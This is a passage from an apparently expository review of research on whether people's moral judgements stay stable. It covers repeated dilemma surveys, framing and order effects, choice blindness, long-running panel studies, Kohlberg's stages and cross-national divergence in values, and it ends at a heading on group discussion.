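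The 55 people with unsteady verdicts and steadier rules considered many features throughout, and the complexity of their rules hardly changed. The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures used the most features, and the weights they gave those features changed the most. Keswani and colleagues report that this change increased strongly from session to session. However, they measured it by adding up the changes between successive sessions, which gives a running total that can't fall and would grow even if people answered at random.

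Better evidence of drift comes from a small neural network that the researchers trained on one session of a person's answers and tested on later sessions. If a person's rule is fixed and her answers are noisy, the network should make many errors, but no more in the fifth session than in the second. For the 153 least steady people, errors became more common with time when the network learned from the first, third or fourth session, though not clearly when it learned from the second. In the researchers' regressions, the increase was only a few percentage points. The difference between people was much larger. When the researchers trained a network on a sample of answers from all of a person's sessions, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Most of what made the least steady people hard to predict was therefore present from the start.

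### Measurement error or real wavering

All these reversals could mean either that people have steady moral views which the surveys record badly, or that people really do judge differently from one day to the next.

Accidental choices explain very little of the change in people's answers. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Someone who was paying no attention would have confirmed a careless choice too, but careless people usually answer fast. On all three controversial pairs, participants took longer to give their unusual answer than their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the evenly divided pair. The evidence from the larger kidney study is less clear. Slower participants were somewhat less stable there too, but those who were unstable in both verdicts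 and rules answered faster than those who were unstable only in their verdicts.

The instability also didn't seem to come from having too much information to keep track of. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as did the three controversial pairs, and people were still 99% stable on it. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. On the controversial pairs, verdicts were less stable when the two patients' total scores were closer by the participant's own weights (the correlation between score difference and stability was 0.43). They also rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size. Erratic answers make a person's estimated weights smaller, so without the rescaling, every pair would look close for an erratic person.

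Some of these people may not have changed their minds. The kidney surveys had no "I can't decide" option, so someone who thought two patients had equal claims had to pick one, and might pick the other next time. This explanation works less well for the sacrificial dilemmas, where an undecided person could answer 4. People who reversed their answers to those dilemmas moved 3.6 points on average, from one fairly definite verdict to another.

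The dilemma results fit best with the idea that people's judgements really do change, but only temporarily. People seem to have a lasting tendency to judge a case one way, but on a given day something leads some of them to judge it the other way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest mood, tiredness, other people's opinions and the way a question is framed as causes, but they did not record any of these. The changes might also be limited to surveys, where answers have no real consequences. People who had to decide such a case in real life might be steadier. The kidney studies have the same weakness, because their participants were members of the public choosing between invented patients, with no stake in the result.

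### Stability, agreement and the passage of time

Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were most consistent over time on the cases where people also agreed with one another, and Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern across their six repeated pairs. This is partly arithmetic, because if 99% of all the answers to a question are the same, hardly anyone can have changed their answer. But people could have disagreed with one another while each kept their own answer, so it is informative that they wavered on the pairs that divided them.

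Close calls probably explain both the disagreement between people and the changes in one person's answers. When one patient is better on almost every feature, people with quite different priorities will choose the same patient, and so will one person whose priorities vary from day to day. When each patient is better on some features, small differences in priorities are enough to change the choice. If this is right, people can agree about the easy pairs without their priorities having converged.

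There is one hint that individual verdicts were settling. Rehren reports that among the 241 people who took part in all three rounds of the dilemma study, the correlation between ratings in consecutive rounds rose from 0.67 to 0.74, and the reversal rate fell from 14% to 12%. Dropout can't explain these changes, because the figures cover the same people throughout. But the margins of error overlap, and participants may have remembered their earlier ratings or become used to the scale.

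The studies are also too short to detect slow change. Participants who completed all five sessions of the larger kidney study took a little over eight days on average, and the dilemma study lasted about two weeks. The researchers did not test whether participants' verdicts moved closer together. There was little reason to expect them to, since the studies gave people no arguments, new facts or chance to talk to each other.

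## Experiments that change the wording, the order or the arguments

In an experiment, researchers can try to change someone's answer instead of just repeating the question a week later. If the person has settled on a verdict, rewording the case or asking about another case first should not change it, because neither makes a moral difference. A good reason should be able to change it, and the new verdict should then last.

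Both tests depend on the experimenter's view of which changes are morally irrelevant and which reasons are good. Most experiments on irrelevant changes study framing effects, which are changes in judgement caused by a case's presentation rather than its content.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked participants to imagine that a disease threatened to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same programmes described by how many people would die, so the certain option became "400 people will die". In the first group 72% chose the certain option, but in the second only 22% did.

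*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. When each participant saw only one of the two descriptions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. For a choice between two options, that is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% of people choosing a given option.

The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies with weak results were mostly missing from the published literature, and a suspicious number of results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers added 93 hypothetical results to fill the gap, the estimate fell to 0.22, or roughly 45% against 55%. This correction relies on a guess about unpublished studies, so 0.22 is a rough estimate. More than four-fifths of the effects came from the disease puzzle or a variant of it. The 25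 effects from scenarios in which nobody's life was at risk averaged 0.43 before correction, which suggests the puzzle is not a special case, though 25 effects is a small sample.

Other changes of wording matter less. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people judged 15 cases, and it made little difference whether they were asked if an act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports a framing experiment on the trolley problem with 1,040 participants, which found no significant difference in their choices. How people have to answer may matter more than the adjective. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) shows that judgements can reverse completely when people express them through a different task, and its last experiment found such reversals within the same people.

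Psychologists had reported a famous effect in which a foul smell or a dirty room made people's moral verdicts harsher. But *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research, found strong signs of publication bias and several failed replications, and concluded that the evidence does not support a real effect. People's verdicts therefore seem to depend much more on the description of a case than on whether the room is dirty or smells bad.

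### How many people a framing effect moves

Most of these experiments show each participant only one version of a case, so they measure how far apart two groups' answers are, not how many individuals would change their answer.

Changing the wording can make a large difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave professional philosophers puzzles like Tversky and Kahneman's. When the options mentioned deaths, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% of a separate group whose options mentioned lives saved. At least 47% of philosophers would have to answer the two versions differently to produce this gap, but the figure could be as high as 89%, if 68% chose the gamble only when they read about deaths and 21% only when they read about lives saved.

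A smaller gap is even less informative. If 60% choose an option under one description and 40% under the other, anywhere from 20% to 100% of people might be changing their answer. For this reason, McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review's conclusion that about 80% of moral intuitions stay the same when the frame changes, which was based on subtracting one group's percentage from the other's.

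The obvious remedy is to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements, though not all. They say nobody had tested moral framing this way before, but McDonald and colleagues counted 19 articles on lives-saved framing alone that had used the same participants for both versions, against 86 that had used different ones. The average effect in those 19 was 0.67, which can't be compared with the 0.50 from the other studies because it is measured relative to how much people's changes of answer vary, while the 0.50 is measured relative to how much the answers themselves vary.

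Asking the same people twice creates two new problems. If people see both versions in one sitting, they may notice the similarity and repeat their first answer, which hides the effect of the wording. If they see the versions a week apart, some will change their answers even if the wording has no effect. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's repeated-dilemma study, published a year later, 14% of verdicts reversed although the wording barely changed. So if 25% of people gave opposite verdicts to two versions a week apart, the new wording might account for less than half of those reversals. A good experiment therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same version twice.

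Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if most people keep the same verdict under different frames, philosophers still have to worry about changes in how strongly people hold it. A philosopher who weighs a firm intuition against a weak one could reach a different theory if the frame changed which felt firmer.

### Order effects in philosophers

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether experience with trolley problems protects professional philosophers from order effects, which occur when people judge a case differently because of the case they saw before it. Philosophers should be hard to mislead with these problems because they have usually argued about them before and thought about which differences between cases matter.

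Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, published in 2012, compared 324 philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. It used trolley cases, cases of moral luck (such as two drunk drivers, one of whom kills someone while the other gets home safely) and cases that contrast doing harm with allowing it. Across all three types, the order of the cases influenced philosophers' judgements as much as everyone else's.

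The 2015 study had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch, a version of the trolley problem with a runaway boxcar. Each participant also rated either Push, the footbridge case, or Drop, in which someone opens a trapdoor and the victim falls into the boxcar's path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

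| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People moved their second rating towards their first. The effect was greatest for Switch, which people on average rated slightly good if they saw it first and slightly bad if they saw it after another case. 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first.

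Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order effects follow a systematic pattern. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* compares this pattern to a ratchet, because people seem willing to make later verdicts stricter but not more lenient. The ratings above only partly fit this description. The largest shift was towards stricter verdicts, but people also rated Drop half a point more leniently right after judging Switch.

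An order effect could reflect learning. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills someone. But this explanation should apply much less to people who already know both cases. About 77% of the philosophers said they were familiar with trolley problems, and their order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among the 20% who claimed expertise or the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Some of these subgroups were small, so expertise might still reduce the effect a little. Among the 99 ethics specialists, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%, though the difference between these increases could be due to chance.

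People therefore probably cannot tell whether their own view has settled. The philosophers who reported stable opinions may have meant that they always defend the same theory, which they could do while rating a case one point higher or lower from one day to the next.

Expertise did not reduce framing effects either. Philosophers were 47 percentage points more likely to gamble when the options mentioned deaths than when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 40 points for other academics. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Some psychologists suggest that such choices are reasonable because "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whatever the order of the puzzles, but the gap shrank when people had already answered a puzzle with the opposite wording.

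### Instructions to reflect

Half of the participants in the 2015 study also received instructions to reflect by thinking of arguments on both sides and considering how they would respond if the case were described differently. The second instruction nearly revealed the purpose of the experiment. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. They took the instructions seriously, spending a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the other participants.

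The participants who reflected for an extra minute rated Push and Drop worse than the other participants did, and were less likely to give the two trolley cases the same rating (39% against 54%). But the order of the cases affected their judgements as much as it affected the others', and so did the way the disease puzzle was described.

Months of thought might have a different effect from a minute's, though many of the philosophers had presumably already thought about such questions for months, and it did not seem to help.

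General principles might make people's verdicts on cases more stable if the principles were stable themselves, but the evidence that they are is mixed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. This result did not replicate in the 2015 study, where the figures were 59% and 62%. But 32% of the philosophers in that study who had judged Drop thought harming someone face to face was better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. The case people judge first can therefore influence the principle they might later use to correct their verdict on it.

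### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their stated opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime.

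The questionnaire was designed to secretly reverse some of the participants' answers. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. A woman who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now saw her agreement marked beside the statement that it should be permitted. The researchers asked each person to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

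Participants failed to notice more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three people who did not know the original answers read transcripts of what participants had said. Counting only the cases where all three agreed, 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original view. Hall and colleagues call this choice blindness.

The reversals that participants missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so they had not been indifferent. They noticed reversals of extreme ratings more often, but still missed 31% of those at the very ends of the scale. Participants who said they generally held strong moral opinions did no better than anyone else.

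It is less clear that their moral views had changed. Nobody asked them to judge the statement again. They saw an answer in their own handwriting, heard the researcher confirm it ("so you do agree that…?") and had to explain it. A participant in that position may trust the form. She might have given her original answer again on a blank questionnaire five minutes later, in which case her view of surveillance was settled and she was only mistaken about what she had written.

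In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues published two experiments on political opinions, with 140 and 232 participants, that addressed this problem. After reversing some answers in a similar way, they asked people to rate the same issues again. The new ratings had moved towards the false answers, and in the first experiment some of this shift remained a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it. People can therefore talk themselves into a view by inventing reasons for it, and those reasons can sustain the view even though it wasn't originally based on any.

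### A second look at the same cases

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) let people go back and correct their first answers, which the order experiments never did. In its main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The two cases in each pair were morally equivalent, so a consistent person should have given them the same rating. In the first round, people rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs.

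Everyone then rated the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens as before, and another saw each pair together. A third group saw each pair together, with their earlier answers and a question about whether those answers were consistent.

| Second round | Average inconsistency before (0–25) | Average inconsistency after | Inconsistent pairs that became consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.1 | 3.7 | 38% |
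| Pairs together | 5.1 | 3.0 | 52% |
| Pairs together, with a question about consistency | 5.3 | 2.8 | 51% |

The last column overstates how often people corrected themselves, because two answers that vary at random will sometimes match by chance. The inconsistency scores are better evidence because they add up the differences across all five pairs, including pairs that people had rated equally the first time, so chance alone would not lower them. Seeing the pairs together reduced inconsistency by 0.27 standard deviations more than seeing them separately. Asking explicitly about consistency had no clear additional effect.

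People therefore tend to make their verdicts more consistent when the conflict is easy to see. But they left 30% of the inconsistent pairs as inconsistent as before, in some cases after admitting that their answers conflicted. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people in Britain, participants recognised inconsistency more often in other people's moral judgements than in their own (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025, *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*). This is one reason to expect discussion to have effects that private reflection cannot.

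A study that only compared answers over time would count some of these corrections as instability, because someone who first rated two equivalent cases 2 and 5, and then rated both 2, has reversed her verdict on the second case. The corrections were also made within one short online experiment, so she might return to 5 the following week.

### Counterexamples and arguments

People also revise principles to fit their verdicts on cases. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel published two experiments in 2015 in which participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle about saving as many lives as possible. The participants then read a dilemma in which following that principle would require something nearly everyone thinks is wrong. After this single counterexample, they agreed with the principle less, and the change was still present several hours later.

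This is the kind of adjustment that reflective equilibrium requires, and it lasted longer than the session. But several hours is too short a time to distinguish a lasting revision from the temporary shifts that make people reverse verdicts from week to week. The experiment also doesn't show that participants improved their view. A utilitarian would say they should have kept the principle and changed their verdict on the dilemma.

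In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether the quality of an argument affects moral judgements. They described a brother and sister who have consensual sex, a case that people usually condemn even when they struggle to say why. Participants then read either a strong or a weak argument in the couple's defence. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had time to deliberate before answering. If people had been giving in to whatever they read, the weak argument should have worked equally well. This is some of the better evidence that reasons can change a moral judgement, but it comes from one unusual case, and participants gave their judgements almost immediately after reading the argument.

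Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer looked for effects outside the laboratory in a study published in 2020. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Campus receipts for 495 of the students suggest that these answers were sincere. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. In a follow-up study with 730 students, agreement rose from 37% before the teaching to 54% a few days after it.

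The classes combined reading with discussion, so the students' own reflection may not have caused the change. The teaching also didn't bring the students closer to agreement. A group with 43% on one side of a question is more divided than a group with 29%, and in the follow-up a clear majority against the claim became an almost even split. An argument can easily increase disagreement at first, because some people accept it before others do. If this argument is good, and more students would accept it with more time, agreement might come later.

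Reasons and reflection can therefore change moral judgements, and a second look can make them more consistent. There is much weaker evidence that reasons and reflection make those judgements stable. The one direct test of whether reflection makes people less sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as in wording or order, found no benefit, and the experiments with counterexamples and arguments tracked people's opinions for only hours or days. A better test would randomly assign some people to reflect on a set of cases, ask everyone about those cases every week for several months, and compare how often the two groups reverse their verdicts.

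## Surveys that follow people and societies for years

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Either many people had changed their minds, or people who held the old view had died and younger people with a different view had replaced them. Panel surveys can distinguish these explanations because they question the same people for years, but polls that question new people each time can't.

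### Settled dispositions and active updating

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how a person's answers change. In both models, y is the person's answer, t is the survey round, and v is the effect of recent influences, such as the news or a conversation.

Active updating: y_t = y_(t−1) + v_t

Settled dispositions: y_t = U + v_t

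In the updating model, a respondent starts from her last answer, so each new influence carries over into the next round. In the settled model, she starts every round from U, a personal baseline formed before the survey began, and any influence is gone by the next round. Even one small change counts as updating if it lasts.

The models give different predictions for a third round. Suppose a man rates an act 3 and then 5. If he is updating, the best guess for his next rating is 5. If he is settled, the best guess is 4, because his two ratings are equally good clues to his baseline. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

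expected y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

The weight φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative, as in the settled model, and approaches 1 if only the more recent one matters. β measures how well the two answers together predict the third, and is 0 if people answer at random. α is a constant that accounts for any change in the average.

Kiley and Vaisey fitted this equation to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. For 75 of the measures, they found no evidence of updating. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, so people's second answer usually predicted their third only slightly better than their first did.

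The method does detect lasting change when there is an obvious cause. For confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, φ was 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of a change of president, and 0.57 in the group that gave all its answers under President Obama.

### How many people changed for good

One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two rounds. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257 should have kept their second answer in the third round, because their first and second answers were equally likely to be the unusual one. In fact 147 kept it, 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that there was evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

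This figure underestimates how many people changed their answer for good. If 37 people did, and the other 220 were equally likely to return to their first answer or keep their second, then 37 + 110 = 147 people would have kept their second answer, which is the number who did. The correction roughly doubles the estimate, to 1.6% of the sample. It would also double the researchers' other estimates, which were below 1% for most questions and never above 5%.

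Even the doubled figures are small, but they cover only two years. If 1.6% of people changed their view for good every two years, and everyone was equally likely to be among them, about 28% would have changed at least once after 40 years. So an opinion that looks almost fixed in a four-year panel can still change in a fair number of people over a lifetime.

In 2021, Vaisey and Kiley retested the same 183 measures with a different method. They compared how well versions of the two models reproduced the averages and spreads of all three rounds of answers, and the relationships among them. The earlier method had tested only how well people's first two answers predicted their third. They analysed the three groups separately, which gave 536 sets of data. A settled model fitted better in 71% of these and an updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. But splitting the sample made rare lasting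 changes harder to detect, so the smaller groups may account for part of the stronger result.

For 69 questions, the settled model fit better in all three groups. The updating model did so for only three questions, those about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar, none of which is a moral view.

### Which moral views changed

The 2020 analysis did find some updating on moral questions:

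| Question | Evidence of lasting change |
|---|---|
| Gay rights, including marriage | Yes, on all six questions |
| Abortion after rape or because of poverty | Yes |
| Premarital sex and sex between teenagers | Yes |
| Many of the other questions about abortion | None |
| Whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die | Only among people aged 30 or under |
| Suicide after bankruptcy | More among older people |
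| Legalising marijuana | Weak |

Kiley and Vaisey attribute the change on gay rights to publicity and to politicians. During the study, Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed gay marriage, and some Republican leaders followed. This can't explain the changes on abortion and premarital sex, which did not become more prominent issues in those years. They suggest that people may have learned about these subjects from the media or from someone they knew, but had no data to test this.

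On most other moral questions, people's answers largely fluctuated around a position they already held, as they did over a few weeks in the studies of repeated dilemmas. On many questions about abortion, people seem to have formed that position by age 18, when they first become eligible for the survey.

These results do not rule out convergence, because the equation, like a test-retest correlation, mainly detects changes in people's relative positions. If everyone's approval of divorce rose by one point, α would absorb the change, and if everyone moved halfway towards the average, β would absorb it. In both cases every person would have changed permanently, but the method would find no updating. Measurement error also pushes φ towards 0.5.

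### Longer panels and life events

Most people don't marry, have a first child or retire in a given four-year period. Studies with longer panels had found that people's attitudes changed after such events. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) tried to reconcile these findings with the evidence for settled views. He used six long-running panels from Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Australia and the United States, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits.

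Lersch found strong evidence that people change persistently through life, and that the changes depend partly on their earlier experiences. The lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year. Change was more varied among people born more recently, so members of younger generations do not all seem to be moving towards the same position.

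It is less clear that life events cause the changes. People who marry may differ from people who don't, and everyone's views may be shifting at the time. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) therefore compares how much people's views changed after an event with how much views changed over the same period among people who had not been through it. The study covers marriage, first parenthood, the end of a marriage, starting work, unemployment and retirement, using four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom that ran for 11 to 36 years. None of the six events had a substantial effect on 40 measures of political opinion.

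Some of these measures, such as attitudes to redistribution and immigration, have a moral side, but the study didn't cover abortion or assisted dying. Someone who has watched a parent die slowly might change her mind about euthanasia even if retirement wouldn't change her view of taxes. Keskintürk also points out that both sides of the wider dispute expect adults to change little, one because early experience fixed their views and the other because their jobs, friends and families mostly stay the same, so the total amount of change can't be used to tell which side is right.

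*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the disagreement arose because researchers kept asking whether people change instead of how much. It measures how much of the systematic differences in people's answers comes from change within individuals. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, such change was common but generally small. In the United States, it was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree. If education mainly made people more willing to revise their views in response to arguments, the opposite result would be more likely, though graduates may have revised their views before they were first surveyed.

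### Kohlberg's stages

Surveys of adults start too late to show how people's moral baselines form. In the best-known study of the earlier years, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and his colleagues interviewed 58 boys every three or four years for two decades. The boys were 10, 13 or 16 at the start. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and others published the long-term results in 1983.

The interviewers presented dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. They scored the reasons a boy gave, not his verdict. At the first of Kohlberg's stages, a boy might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. At the fourth, he might say that society depends on people obeying the law. At the fifth, he would appeal to rights, such as the right to life, that laws ought to protect.

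Kohlberg claimed that people pass through the stages in a fixed order, though many stop before the last one. The interviews fitted this claim well. No participant skipped a stage, and scores fell from one interview to the next in only about 4% of cases, few enough that scoring errors could explain them. But hardly anyone reached the end state of moral reasoning, if there is one. Only a small minority reached the fifth stage, and the researchers had removed the sixth from their scoring manual because they found too few clear examples.

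People can also come to reason in the same way and still reach different verdicts. Two people at the fourth stage can disagree about what Heinz should do, and someone can progress from fear of prison to respect for the law while always saying that he must not steal. Kohlberg expected people at the highest stages to agree more often, but so few participants reached them that the study is weak evidence for this.

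The main criticism of Kohlberg is that his ranking of the stages presents one moral outlook as the natural goal of development. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with him, argued in 1982 that he had built his theory on interviews with boys and undervalued reasoning about care and relationships, which she thought was more typical of women. Later reviews found little difference between men's and women's scores, which weakens the claim that the scoring is unfair to women but doesn't show that the scoring gives enough credit to reasoning about care.

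The criticism is stronger when it concerns culture. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed studies from 27 countries and found the middle stages almost everywhere, but no fifth-stage reasoning in any of the traditional village societies. Kohlberg's defenders can reply that people need certain experiences, such as formal education, to reach that stage, and critics that the fifth stage is just how educated people in modern cities talk about morality. The interviews can't show which side is right, because a fixed order of development doesn't show that the later stages are better.

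### How a society changes when nobody does

Even if most adults keep their moral views, a society's views can change through generational replacement, as the young take the place of the old. Suppose a society has four generations of 25 people each. Five people in the oldest generation approve of divorce, followed by 10, 15 and 20 in the younger ones. Nobody changes their mind, but every 20 years the oldest generation dies and is replaced by a new one in which 20 people approve.

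| | Oldest | Second oldest | Second youngest | Youngest | Total approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 of 100 |
| After 20 years | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 65 of 100 |
| After 40 years | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 75 of 100 |
| After 60 years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 of 100 |

An even split has become a large majority, even though no one has been persuaded by an argument. A panel survey would find that each person's view was stable, while a series of ordinary polls would find that public opinion was moving, and both would be correct. The movement stops at 80% only because each new generation in the example is like the last. If the next generation were more opposed to divorce, the trend would reverse.

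Replacement is also slow. Approval in the example never rises by more than 15 points in 20 years, so if a real society moved that far in five years, many of its members must have changed their minds.

American opinion on gay marriage and on marijuana seems to have changed in different ways. Both became more accepted, but Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their view of gay marriage, while the change on marijuana came mainly from younger generations replacing older ones. The contrast may be less sharp, because in a 2021 analysis Vaisey and Kiley found lasting change in individuals' views on marijuana in at least one of the three groups they studied.

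Conversely, everyone can change while disagreement stays the same. Suppose people in the countryside rate the acceptability of divorce 2 out of 10 on average and people in the city rate it 5. A generation later, the averages are 4 and 7. Both groups have become more accepting on average, but the gap is still three points. If the city's average had risen to 8 instead, the gap would have grown to four points even though both groups had moved in the same direction.

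### Whether countries are moving together

Many social scientists expected the world's values to converge as countries industrialised, traded and watched the same films. Jackson and Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that had each taken part more than once. The survey has run in seven rounds since 1981.

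For each of 40 questions, the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and took the standard deviation of those averages in each round. A rising standard deviation means countries are moving apart. Each country counts once, whatever its population, so the results describe differences between nations, not between people worldwide.

Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, and most of all on moral ones. Six of the seven questions with the strongest divergence were about whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified. The seventh was about whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between the first and last rounds, the standard deviation rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia.

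These percentages depend partly on which countries took part. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses included 11 countries in the first round and 52 in the last, and adding more varied countries could increase the spread even if no country had changed. They therefore repeated the test with 33 countries that had data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and still found a modest divergence. Averaged over all the questions, a country's distance from the world median was about 0.01 higher in the two later decades than in the 1990s, and it did not rise significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. On the seven most divergent questions, too, most of the increase came in the first five rounds.

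Countries can diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. On other questions, countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

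*Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (Kaasa and Minkov, 2020), an earlier study, found the same divergence on moral questions when it compared the same 18 countries in 1995–98 and 2010–14. The countries' views of homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide moved apart, although acceptance of all four was growing. Differences in the importance people gave to family, work and religion stayed about the same. But the countries converged on the qualities parents want in their children, generally shifting from obedience and religion towards independence and responsibility. This partly conflicts with the later finding on obedience, perhaps because the later study covered more countries and a longer period.

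### Whether the other countries are only late

A wide gap between countries could be temporary. Suppose three countries all rate divorce at 0.1, then one moves to 0.9, another moves to 0.5, and the third has not yet moved. The standard deviation has risen from 0 to 0.33, but it will return to 0 if the other two eventually reach 0.9. Forty years of divergence therefore can't rule out later convergence.

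The political scientist Christian Welzel has found some evidence that countries are on the same path. He studies what he calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. According to *Cultures and Persons*, these values have risen in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 nations, Welzel also found that growing wealth and rising emancipative values each predicted the other. If this is a general pattern, these values should rise in poorer countries as they get richer.

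Jackson and Medvedev found reasons to doubt that values will converge as countries grow richer. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, the averages for Africa and Asia barely moved, and on some questions countries such as Pakistan moved away from the Western position. Wealthier countries in Europe had more distinctive values, but wealth and distinctiveness were not clearly linked in Asia or Africa. Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes in both 2000 and 2020, yet their views of homosexuality moved apart. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth and power may lead some countries to reaffirm their own traditions. They did not test this explanation directly, and some of the Asian and African countries may not have been rich long enough for a new generation to grow up in comfort.

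Jackson and Medvedev also conclude that values have converged within regions. They found that the association between being close together on the map and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. This evidence is indirect, because the association would also rise if neighbours' values stayed equally far apart while those of distant countries diverged. However, Akaliyski and Welzel's *Clashing Values* (2020) found a growing cultural divide within Europe between 1990 and 2014, most visible in emancipative values. The divide followed a new geopolitical division after the collapse of communism.

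Disagreement among people in the same country has risen in some countries and fallen in others, with no general trend. Countries whose citizens agreed more with one another tended to differ more from the rest of the world. Jackson and Medvedev mention Sweden and Norway, where people increasingly agree that divorce and abortion can be justified, and China and Ghana, where people have come to agree on different values. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a country's average can be near the end of a scale only if most of its people answer near that end. But the pattern also means that growing agreement within each country could leave the world more divided.

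More recent data suggest that education may be one source of convergence. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, people with more education had values significantly closer to those of Americans than people with less education. Income and social status did not show the same pattern. The study compares people with different amounts of schooling and doesn't follow them over time, so people who already held these values may have been more likely to stay in education. Schooling also expanded in much of the world during the decades when countries' moral views were moving apart, so if it moved people towards Western values, the effect was not enough to prevent the divergence.

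## Discussion in human groups

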